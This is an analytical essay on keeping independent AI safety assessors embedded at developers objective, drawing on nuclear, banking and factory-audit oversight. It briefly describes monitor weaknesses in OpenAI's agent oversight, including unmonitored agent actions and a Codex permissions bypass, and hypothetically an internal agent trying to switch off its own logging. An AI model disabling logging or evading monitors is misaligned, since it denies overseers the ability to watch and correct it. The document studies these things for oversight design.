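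Experience in the job had the opposite effect from familiarity with a site. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though each additional year added fewer than the last. Seven extra training courses also corresponded to about one more reported violation per audit. Auditors who move to another site keep their experience and training and lose only their knowledge of the old site.

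There is also some evidence that good relations help. In another study of thousands of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially if the auditors were highly trained. An auditor can be cooperative without staying for years, so this is better evidence for building trust than for long postings.

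### David Beim at the New York Fed

Both sets of studies concern inspectors who came and went. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, examined supervisors who dealt with large banks continuously. William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had asked him to find out what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), Dudley gave him a team of eight senior staff.

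Beim's report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and a workplace where people were reluctant to disagree. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quoted a supervisor Beim's team interviewed: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in." Beim's report became public years later through a lawsuit between the Fed and former employee Carmen Segarra.

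The supervisor's remark is ambiguous. If new supervisors changed their outlook within three weeks, no practical limit on the length of postings could prevent it. But the supervisor may have meant that newcomers quickly adopted the habits of an office where deference was already normal, in which case replacing individuals would achieve little unless the office changed too. Beim relied on staff recollections after a disaster and had no comparison group, so he could not show how common capture was or which failures it caused.

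In 1997 Beim had also advised the New York Fed to spend more time understanding the businesses it supervised and to monitor them continuously, rather than rely on one year-end examination. The two reports are compatible, because supervisors can know a bank well and still be reluctant to challenge it. So evaluators who want continuous access to AI developers will probably need separate protection for their independence of mind.

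The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, which argues for ending the Fed's regulatory role, objects that Beim treated capture as a managerial problem and neglected its causes. The think tank expects capture to grow with regulators' power. It has a point, since better management cannot remove the attraction of a well-paid job at a bank, though how that attraction affects supervisors is less obvious than it seems.

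### When the prospect of a job makes supervisors stricter

The movement of staff between regulators and industry is known as the revolving door. It would reward leniency where an employer wants a former official with friends at the agency, and toughness where an employer wants someone who understands the rules thoroughly and has proved it in difficult cases.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on accounting cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The results suggested that, on average, the prospect of private work made the lawyers tougher while they were still at the agency. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector during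 periods of intense enforcement, which is hard to explain if banks were hiring them mainly to reward leniency.

Both studies describe averages, so some officials could still have gone easy on a future employer. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A securities lawyer can join a law firm that defends companies in similar cases, while an AI auditor's most likely new employer may be the host or one of its rivals. Finding a hidden vulnerability would show a developer that the auditor has useful skills. Reporting that senior managers ignored a warning would show less technical skill and might cause more resentment. The hope of a job could therefore make a resident more eager to report technical faults but more lenient about management failures.

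### How the nuclear regulator protects objectivity

The NRC has traditionally moved resident inspectors to another plant after no more than seven years. Its Inspection Manual Chapter 0102, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, does not contain that limit. The chapter also does not restrict how many sites an inspector serves at or how long they work as a resident, provided their performance remains acceptable.

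Under the chapter, an objective inspector is "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards the operator and its employees. An inspector who has become hostile after a long dispute therefore falls short, as does one who has become too friendly. The NRC uses several safeguards:

- Residents spend at least one week of each calendar year inspecting another site.
- Their managers talk to them several times a week and, where practicable, watch each of them at work at least once a year.
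- Managers tour the plant, which lets them compare its condition with the inspector's account of it.
- Managers record each inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal and must act immediately if a pattern suggests the inspector is losing it.
- A regional administrator or deputy should visit each site at least once every two years.

One week at another plant gives a resident something to compare with, but it probably can't undo the effect of the other 51 weeks. The managers' visits look more useful because they bring in someone who has not spent the year there. Managers also have to consider whether the inspector independently verifies the operator's claims, which is one of the first habits a resident might lose.

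Some of the rules protect the operator. Senior NRC officials ask plant managers for their opinion of the inspection programme and must check any complaints. This could expose a hostile inspector, but it may also give inspectors a reason to avoid offending managers. NRC managers must also ensure that inspectors do not track trends in minor issues. That rule would suit AI poorly, because a series of small monitoring failures may be the first evidence of a large one.

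The NRC replaced the 2013 version of the chapter on 18 March 2025. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 25-004* (2025), the revision updated the format and clarified requirements, so the basic approach did not change much. The March 2025 version was still current on 28 August 2026, according to a manual contents list from the NRC (2026).

On the same day in 2025, the agency replaced its 2018 instructions for handovers between residents. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how outgoing inspectors transfer their duties and make sure their successors know the site well enough to inspect it and respond to an emergency. Handovers make rotation less disruptive, although a written note cannot transfer an employee's trust to the new resident.

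### Whether bank examiners should live with the banks

American bank supervisors have questioned whether examiners should be resident at all. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reconsidered its use of resident examiners after a 2013 peer review that included supervisors from other countries. It still stations examiners at the largest banks. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the agency could do more about the risk of regulatory capture.

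Moving examiners to the agency's own offices reduces daily contact but preserves their right to information. This may be a reasonable trade-off in banking, but it would be less attractive at an AI developer if informal warnings were the main benefit of working on site.

In his proposal for supervising AI developers, Wills suggests rotating supervisors at least every five years and moving some work traditionally done on site elsewhere. He also recommends examining the same issue at several companies at once. A resident who has seen only one developer may come to think its practices are normal, whereas an assessor who has seen how three developers monitor their agents can recognise when one developer's monitoring is unusually weak.

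### How long a posting at an AI developer should last

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because AI systems change quickly. Where that is not yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with further investigations after serious incidents. However, an evaluation organisation can provide continuous assessment without keeping the same staff in place.

The assessments of 2026 suggest that the right length for a posting depends on the task. METR's employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks. At OpenAI, investigators needed a third visit to correct their misunderstanding of one recurring word. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI lasted four months, which may be enough to test a specific claim about a model but is a short time to learn how a whole company makes decisions.

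A simple calculation shows why. If an auditor needs L months to learn the host's systems and stays for T months, the share of the posting left after the learning period is

1 − L/T.

| Length of posting | Share left if learning takes two months | Share left if learning takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 83% | 75% |
| 18 months | 89% | 83% |
| 24 months | 92% | 88% |
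| 36 months | 94% | 92% |
| 7 years | 98% | 96% |

Extending a posting from four months to a year makes a large difference, but there is little further gain from extending it from two years to seven. The learning periods are assumptions, since nobody has measured how long an auditor takes to learn an AI developer's systems. The formula treats the learning period as wasted, although the Florida results suggest newcomers notice things residents have stopped seeing.

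Rapid change at AI developers weakens the case for very long postings. Detailed knowledge of an agent monitor may be out of date within months, whereas an inspector's knowledge of a reactor can remain useful for years. The changes might also keep residents more alert, because they always have something unfamiliar to examine. A posting of one to two years seems a sensible starting point, but this suggestion is based on the reasoning above, not on a trial in AI.

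Staggering postings would preserve knowledge better than replacing everyone at once. In a team of six on 18-month postings, one person would leave every three months, and the other five could help the replacement. If METR kept teams of that size at four developers, it would need 24 residents at a time and 16 replacements a year, which is unrealistic for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

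Rotation has another drawback if the developer knows when an auditor will leave. The developer could delay answering an awkward request until the person who understands its importance has gone. The outgoing auditor should therefore hand over a list of unanswered requests and unresolved concerns, along with any notes on how the systems work.

The small number of experts also limits what rotation can achieve. A cooling-off period may stop an outgoing resident from moving straight to another developer, so residents will often return to the evaluator's own office. The replacement may already be friends with the host's engineers, since METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies. Such a replacement would have a fresh view of the company's systems but little social distance from the people who built them.

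### Review by colleagues who stay outside

An evaluation organisation could keep its residents in place for longer if colleagues who are not embedded reviewed their work. Wills's safeguards against capture include peer review and appointing someone to argue the opposite case. The reviewer would read the resident's evidence before hearing the company's explanation, and look for assumptions the resident had accepted without testing.

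This would provide some of the distance that a resident loses, but the reviewer would have to see enough to disagree sensibly. In the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, the researchers' devices never left the building, so a colleague reviewing that evidence would have had to go there too. The Hugging Face investigators found short transcript excerpts hard to interpret, and an outside reviewer who lacked context would sometimes object to something that the resident understood correctly.

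A resident could answer almost any criticism by saying the reviewer doesn't know the company. One way around this is to let a reviewer who disagrees require another test, but not overrule the resident. For instance, if the resident believes a monitor's blind spot is harmless, the two could agree on an attack that would succeed if the blind spot were harmful.

Colleagues from the auditor's own organisation would still share its interest in keeping access to the host. A reviewer from a second evaluation organisation would face less of that pressure, but the host would have to trust another group with its secrets.

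The reviewer should also see the concerns that the resident decided not to pursue. A captured auditor may report accurately on the faults they still consider important but leave out those they have learned to excuse. Residents could keep a dated log of every concern they drop and why. The reviewer could then check whether the reasons are supported by evidence and whether they become weaker over the course of the posting.

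## How a finding is checked, rated and approved

After a concern passes review by the resident's colleagues, their organisation still has to decide whether to sign it as a finding. The resident's superiors and the host company usually get a chance to change it first. Some of their changes correct mistakes and others soften a true finding, and an outsider who sees only the final version often can't tell which happened.

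### From a failed pump to a white finding

In a hypothetical example of the NRC's process, a resident inspector learns that a backup cooling pump failed to start in a routine test, 73 days after it last passed one. The inspector finds in the maintenance records that the plant had skipped a scheduled oil change, which ruined a bearing.

The inspector first has to establish a performance deficiency, meaning that the plant broke a requirement or its own standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. A skipped oil change qualifies. The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. A deficiency is more than minor if someone could reasonably see it as a precursor to a significant event, if it could become a more serious safety concern if left uncorrected, or if it harmed one of the NRC's safety objectives, such as having emergency equipment ready to work.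 The agency's inspection manual gives worked examples of deficiencies that are minor and deficiencies that are more than minor. The plant must still correct a minor problem, but the inspector normally leaves it out of the public report.

The pump would not have worked in an emergency, so the problem is more than minor and becomes a finding. The inspector rates it using a set of screening questions, and most findings are rated green, the lowest grade, at this stage. If the questions aren't enough to rate it, a risk analyst estimates how much the fault added to the probability of core damage over a year.

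| Colour | Added yearly probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Below 10^-6 (one in a million) |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Red | Above 10^-4 (one in 10,000) |

Suppose the reactor's core damage frequency is higher by 3 × 10^-5 a year while the pump is out of action. Nobody knows when the bearing gave way, so the analyst assumes that it happened halfway between the two tests. That puts the pump out of action for 36.5 days, or a tenth of a year. The added probability is

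3 × 10^-5 × 0.1 = 3 × 10^-6,

which makes the finding white.

Because the result is worse than green, it goes to a Significance and Enforcement Review Panel of managers and specialists from the regional office and headquarters. They question the analyst's assumptions and agree on a preliminary rating. The agency sends the rating and the reasons for it to the plant's operator. The operator can accept it, reply in writing, or ask for a regulatory conference, which the public can usually attend.

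At the conference, the operator in this example presents vibration readings showing that the bearing was sound until 11 days before the failed test. This means the pump was out of action for only 0.03 of a year, which lowers the added probability to 9 × 10^-7. The finding changes from white to green, although the fault and the risk model are the same. If the agency doubts the readings, it keeps the finding white.

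A senior regional official, normally the regional administrator, signs the final letter. The operator then has 30 days to appeal. In general, it can do so only on the grounds that the agency departed from its own guidance or ignored facts about the plant that the operator had supplied in time. An operator cannot appeal just because it disagrees with the agency's modelling assumptions. An operator that did not request a conference or reply in writing loses the right to appeal.

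An operator can get a rating lowered by contesting it. In 2013, contractors at Arkansas Nuclear One dropped a generator component weighing hundreds of tons, which killed a worker and damaged equipment serving both reactors. The NRC's preliminary rating was red for one reactor and yellow for the other. After a public conference with the operator, Entergy, the final rating was yellow for both. The agency had published its first rating and its reasons for the second, so critics who thought the change was lenient could challenge those reasons.

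The scheme may be changing. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and guidance within 18 months, by late November 2026, and to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens. The steps and colour bands above are part of that process. The NRC sets them out in its inspection manual, which it can amend without passing a new regulation, so a rating issued after the deadline needs checking against the manual's current edition.

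Even under the older rules, many findings had no core damage figure. Emergency planning and security have their own rating procedures. When the numbers are too uncertain, the manual lets the panel use qualitative criteria, such as how much safety margin remained and whether operators could have recovered. An assessor at an AI company would nearly always lack reliable numbers.

### How colleagues vet a bank examiner's conclusion

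American bank examiners also have their conclusions reviewed before the bank receives them, a step called vetting. At the Federal Reserve, an examiner presents the evidence and a proposed conclusion to managers and to specialists who cover the same subject at other banks. The specialists can tell whether a weakness is unusual, and the managers decide what goes into the letter to the bank. Banks can appeal important decisions within the agency.

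The public sees almost none of this vetting. The NRC publishes its resident inspectors' assessments every quarter, but bank ratings and most examination findings are confidential. Outsiders normally learn that vetting weakened a finding only after a bank fails or an employee sues.

Vetting can also require so much evidence that findings arrive late. When the Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, staff described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion. Such pressure can delay findings even when none are rejected, because examiners who expect tough vetting will spend longer gathering evidence.

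### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

The best-known dispute over vetting involves Carmen Segarra, whose lawsuit brought public attention to David Beim's report on the New York Fed. Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed as a senior examiner in late 2011. She was assigned to Goldman Sachs, where she examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest. One deal she looked at was a takeover in which Goldman advised the company being bought while owning a large stake in the buyer.

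Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. According to her lawsuit, legal and compliance specialists who worked on other banks supported her. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, objected that the bank's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Segarra thought this section fell well short of the guidance. She refused to change her conclusion, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, about seven months after she started.

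Segarra said the Fed had fired her for standing by the finding. The Fed said its decision was based on her performance. A federal judge threw out her case in 2014 because the guidance was advisory, so Goldman's failure to follow it was not a breach of law covered by the whistleblower statute. An appeals court agreed the next year, but no court decided whether her finding was right.

Segarra had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. ProPublica described a meeting at which a Goldman executive told examiners that some consumer laws did not apply to clients who were wealthy enough. A colleague replied, "You didn't hear that," when Segarra mentioned the remark to him afterwards.

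The evidence points to two separate findings that were argued as one. The first, that Goldman had no conflict-of-interest policy, was too strong because the bank had a written section on the subject, and Silva was right to challenge it. Silva's objection did not answer the second finding, that what Goldman had did not meet the Fed's guidance. A good review would have dropped the first finding, checked the second against the guidance line by line, and recorded why the Fed accepted or rejected it.

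On the public record, part of the finding needed correcting, and the rest may well have been sound. The timing of the dismissal makes suppression plausible but doesn't prove it, because an employer can have real complaints about an employee whose finding is right. The recordings are strong evidence of how the team talked, but they were made by one party to the dispute, and only selected extracts were broadcast. The Fed could have avoided much of this uncertainty by keeping Segarra's original conclusion on file next to the version her managers preferred.

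### Channels for formal dissent

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with a draft document can file a non-concurrence, a written objection that managers must answer before they issue the document. To challenge an established position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel that was not involved in the original decision examines the opinion, a senior official rules on it, and the employee can appeal the ruling.

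Michael Peck, the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that newly studied earthquake faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He said the plant should shut down until the operator had shown that its equipment could withstand the shaking. He filed a non-concurrence and then, in 2013, a differing professional opinion. The review panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014.

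The agency rejected Peck's dissent, and the plant kept running. But other people can read his reasons and the agency's reply and judge for themselves, which they can't do with Segarra's finding. A dissent channel also gives managers some protection, because they can overrule an examiner without appearing to hide the evidence. It does little to help employees who think that using it will damage their careers. After the Segarra recordings appeared, the Federal Reserve Board asked whether differing views within its examination teams were reaching decision-makers. In 2016 its inspector general reported that employees' willingness to share their views varied.

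AI assessors need a channel of this kind inside their own organisations, because those organisations have reasons to stay on good terms with a developer. Charnock and colleagues propose that individual evaluators should be free to report serious safety concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their employer. They would also let assessors publish unresolved disagreements with the developer alongside the findings. Neither proposal quite covers an assessor whose own organisation has toned down a finding that is serious but involves no wrongdoing, but a signed minority note in the published report would cover that case.

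### An AI finding under the 2026 terms

One of the claims Apollo is testing in its assignment at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during the company's internal use. Suppose an approved OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that an internal agent once tried to switch off its own logging.

Apollo first has to check whether the finding is true. The researcher can look for the transcript, ask a colleague to read it without telling them what to expect, and check whether the agent was following a user's instruction. The terms that thezvi reproduces leave this step to Apollo. Checking matters more when AI agents have done the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation.

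The host then checks the facts. OpenAI might point out that the attempt took place in a test designed to provoke it, which would make the finding irrelevant to internal use. Charnock and colleagues would limit the time for this check.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) lists time to fix findings before publication among the company's principles for outside assessors. Computer security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, because attackers could otherwise use it. The same reasoning applies to a gap in a monitor, but not to a finding that managers ignored an alert. Nobody can exploit that finding, so delaying its publication protects only the company's reputation.

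### What OpenAI can remove from Apollo's reports

Apollo will write two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. The table lists what OpenAI can keep out of the reports under the terms Apollo has published.

| Material | Can OpenAI keep it out? | What Apollo may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion | OpenAI may request its redaction | How the redaction affects Apollo's conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
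| A finding that is merely unfavourable | No | The finding itself |
| Something Apollo knows only from talking to staff | Yes, by declining to attest to it | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |
| Something staff mentioned that Apollo has established independently | Only if it is confidential | The finding, subject to redaction |
| The conditions and limits of Apollo's work | No | An explanation of them |

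The ban on removing unfavourable findings offers limited protection because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence and leave the conclusion. Suppose Apollo wrote that a monitor had missed nine of 14 attempts to disable logging because it did not read a certain kind of file. After redaction, the sentence might be cut to "the monitor missed some attempts", and readers would not learn that it had missed most of them. Apollo could add that the missing evidence was important, but readers would have to trust Apollo on this.

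It is also unclear who makes the final decision on redactions. According to Apollo's summary, OpenAI requests them, while Infobae reports that OpenAI can make them itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on oversight and dispute resolution, but Apollo's summary names nobody who could overrule OpenAI if the two disagreed about whether a passage was confidential. A referee acceptable to both, with clearance to read the passage, could settle such disputes without making it public.

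### Attestation of what staff said

In the example, Apollo has the engineer's account but may not have found the transcript. It can't publish that account unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way.

This rule makes sense because people misremember, exaggerate and repeat rumours, and an engineer who chats with an assessor isn't speaking for the company. A formal statement is also more useful than a remark because OpenAI would have to answer for it if it turned out to be false. But the rule lets the company veto testimony, which is often the only evidence of what managers knew, while it could not veto a document within the agreed scope. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argued that the programme's structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

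Apollo's right to report a refusal limits the damage, but how much depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose readers think a claim by staff is as likely to be true as false. If OpenAI declines to attest to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, readers who learn of a refusal can conclude that the claim is 80% likely to be true. If OpenAI declines every request as a matter of policy, readers learn nothing from a refusal about whether the claim is true. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it asked for and how many OpenAI gave.

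### How publication terms compare

In public, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish than they first offered in negotiations. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

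Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

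Anthropic's distinction is awkward because the company may approve reports from new firms, whose independence the public knows least about. Accenture's Faculty was new to the role, and Anthropic had not yet settled how Faculty's findings would be reported.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What the host may remove | May the assessor disclose removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | Detailed report | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of scope and terms | Yes; the report describes their significance |
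| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | No |
| METR's residency at Anthropic | Whatever METR chooses to publish | Limited material, at Anthropic's request | Not reported |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on conclusions |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Yes, including whether it affects conclusions |

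Apollo's redaction terms are close to the proposal and much better than those for the monitoring pilot, but they cover only Apollo. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public, so a serious weakness in a model that OpenAI never releases could stay private.

Charnock and colleagues take their redaction limits from Amodei's essay. These limits would let a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method that rewards deception is both a trade secret and a safety problem.

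Removing text without a trace is worse than redacting it visibly, because a visible redaction at least shows readers where to be careful. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report does not mark each place where it left out supporting context.

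Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if companies blocked only bad reports, the published ones would make the industry look safer than it was. Readers could partly correct for this by counting the assessments disclosed without findings. The paper recommends guarantees that developers cannot block publication, which would rule out such a clause.

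### Review that corrects and review that dilutes

A host's review can leave fewer errors in a report and still make it misleading, because a host has little reason to point out findings that are rated too low. Suppose an assessor rates 100 weaknesses on a scale like the NRC's. Ten ratings are one grade too high, ten are one grade too low, and 80 are right. The host contests the ten high ratings and gets eight corrected. It also persuades the assessor to lower four of the correct ratings. The report now has 16 wrong ratings instead of 20, but 14 of them are too low.

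| | Too high | Correct | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the host's review | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| After the host's review | 2 | 84 | 14 |

The review has cut the number of errors from 20 to 16, so the host can fairly claim to have made the report more accurate. But the errors used to balance out, and now 14 of the 16 favour the host.

The NRC's procedure also favors milder ratings. An operator can contest a white rating, but nobody outside the agency can appeal against a milder green one, and green findings don't go before the panel. The usual remedy is to limit more strictly what the host may contest, but this would prevent some good corrections. It would be better to add a reviewer who looks for findings that are too mild. The assessor's colleagues who work outside the host could do this before the host sees the draft.

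Some changes between drafts of the Hugging Face report reflected better evidence, which OpenAI supplied after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Clearer wording helps all readers, but a change of emphasis can make the most serious finding less prominent without altering it.

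Changes that correct errors usually come with evidence that a third person could check, such as a missing log or a date. If a host asks for a softer word without offering new evidence, the assessor should be suspicious, especially when the word describes how serious a finding is. The assessor could keep each draft with the host's comments so that an outside reviewer can compare them later.

Leaving out a near miss because it did no harm is another way to dilute a report, according to Charnock and colleagues. The failed pump in the nuclear example also did no harm, but the NRC would still rate it, because the NRC's scale measures how much more likely an accident became.

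### Rating without a shared scale

A Reuters report in *The Straits Times* described two of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in the OpenAI monitoring pilot. One exploit could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. The other was a potential way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. The field has no agreed way to decide whether one of these is ten times as serious as the other or about equally serious.

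Computer security has a partial answer in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which grades software flaws from 0 to 10 by factors such as how easily an attacker could use them and what the attacker would gain. It would give the Codex flaw a sensible score. It fits the monitoring flaw less well, because that danger depends on whether an agent is likely to do something worth hiding, and the system doesn't account for the software's own motives.

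Borrowing the nuclear bands would not help yet. Suppose an assessor finds that a monitor has been missing a tenth of agent activity, and that if an agent did something seriously harmful out of the monitor's sight, the other safeguards would fail to stop it one time in ten. The added yearly probability of serious harm is then

p × 0.1 × 0.1,

where p is the probability that an agent attempts such a thing in a given year. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on how often pumps fail. Nobody has a comparable record for p. If one competent assessor puts it at one in 10,000 and another at one in ten, the first gets 10^-6, at the very bottom of white, and the second gets 10^-3, ten times the threshold for red. They have the same evidence about the monitor and disagree only about a number that neither can measure.

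Without a rating scale, the host and the assessor negotiate over wording. An operator that wants a white finding lowered must show that the pump was out of action for less time or that the risk model is wrong. By contrast, a developer that wants "serious" changed to "notable" can argue that the word sounds alarmist, and the assessor has no threshold to cite in response. Such small changes are hard to resist and almost impossible for outsiders to detect.

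Rules about which findings must go to a senior official or a board need a threshold, so the gap also leaves people unsure when to escalate. It also makes companies hard to compare. If one report describes "several vulnerabilities" at Anthropic and another describes "several new vulnerabilities" at OpenAI, readers can't tell which company has the bigger problem. An assessor who had worked inside both might have a fair idea, but Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in October would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

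Charnock and colleagues suggest a standard rating system for summary reports of assessments whose scope and methods are similar enough to compare, but they don't propose the grades. Until someone does, assessors could report separately how much activity a fault exposed, for how long, what an agent could have done with it, and which other safeguards remained. The first two can often be measured. A reader who disagreed with the assessor about one of these could then substitute another value and see how much the conclusion changed.

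## What happens after a finding is approved

An approved finding improves safety only if someone at the host changes something. The auditor usually tells the managers of the faulty system first, and that is often enough. If they disagree or do nothing, the auditor needs to reach someone who can overrule them.

### From a responsible executive to the public

Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the company's response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could do this job. This would stop the assessed team from handling the criticism alone, but the senior employee would still work for the company and might lack the standing to delay a profitable release.

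Serious or unresolved findings would then go to the board or an equivalent body. Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which have quite different powers. OpenAI's committee can order safety measures, including halting a model's release, under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic designed its trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, to choose a majority of the board, but appointing better directors is a slow way to deal with a fault in a running system.

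Neither body can act on a finding it never hears about, so someone has to define which findings each should receive. Charnock and colleagues leave this difficult question open. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, pointed to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. A deadline would be easier to agree on. For example, any finding still open after 30 days could go to the board automatically, regardless of how serious anyone thought it was.

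Charnock and colleagues note that a resident can check every week whether the company has acted on a finding, whereas an assessor on a fixed visit may not learn until the next visit that the company ignored it.

They would also let assessors send a largely unredacted report to a government body in exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety. They expect this to be difficult to arrange as long as developers can refuse to host assessors.

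The assessor can also tell the public. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence, so it relies on outsiders to study the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that METR may publicly question any redactions Anthropic requires.

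Publicity can get a company to respond quickly. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis and new safety measures within weeks, and defended the company's heavy redactions. But a company can promise changes without making them, and publicity is a poor way to get a weakness fixed if attackers could exploit it first.

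METR's account of its spring pilot at Anthropic describes no formal escalation route. Even so, Anthropic fixed a bug that had left some subordinate agents' work unmonitored less than 24 hours after METR found it. A company has little reason to resist a quick, easy repair, so an escalation route matters more when the remedy is to delay a release or retrain a model.

### Who can stop the work

A federal inspector in an American slaughterhouse can stop production immediately, for instance by tagging a dirty machine so that nobody may use it. The company can appeal, but it may not use the machine in the meantime.

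The NRC's resident inspectors have no such personal power over a reactor. They normally take a concern to their regional managers, and the agency can order an immediate shutdown. The reactor's licence also lists conditions under which the operator must shut it down within hours, such as the loss of certain emergency equipment. A resident who notices one of these conditions only has to point it out.

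No AI assessor is known to have either kind of power. The terms reported for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI cover access and publication, but include no right to halt a training run or a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is right about formal power but gives too little weight to publicity, since expelling METR after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic.

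Governments can already stop AI models in some circumstances. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Reuters did not attribute the suspension to an outside assessor's finding.

### Davis-Besse: inspectors who saw the signs

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole the size of an American football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel while NRC resident inspectors were working at the plant. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

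A 2004 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that inspectors had known about boric acid on the vessel lid and about air monitors that kept clogging with it, but had not recognised what these signs meant. They had little training in this kind of corrosion. The NRC also thought well of the operator, FirstEnergy, and so inspected less and asked fewer questions. An NRC task force had concluded in 2002 that the agency failed to combine the information it already had.

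The NRC had another chance to catch the problem. Other plants had found cracked nozzles, and in August 2001 the agency asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by 31 December, but the agency never issued it and accepted a shutdown on 16 February instead.

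The NRC's inspector general concluded that this decision was driven largely by a desire to save FirstEnergy money. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal test was only whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed the criticism. FirstEnergy shares the blame. It later acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about the reactor's condition, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

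The residents on site didn't recognize the significance of what they observed, so it never became a finding. Headquarters failed by agreeing to the delay when NRC staff had a well-founded concern about the nozzles and had drafted an order. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole at the time, but the delay left a badly weakened reactor running for 47 more days.

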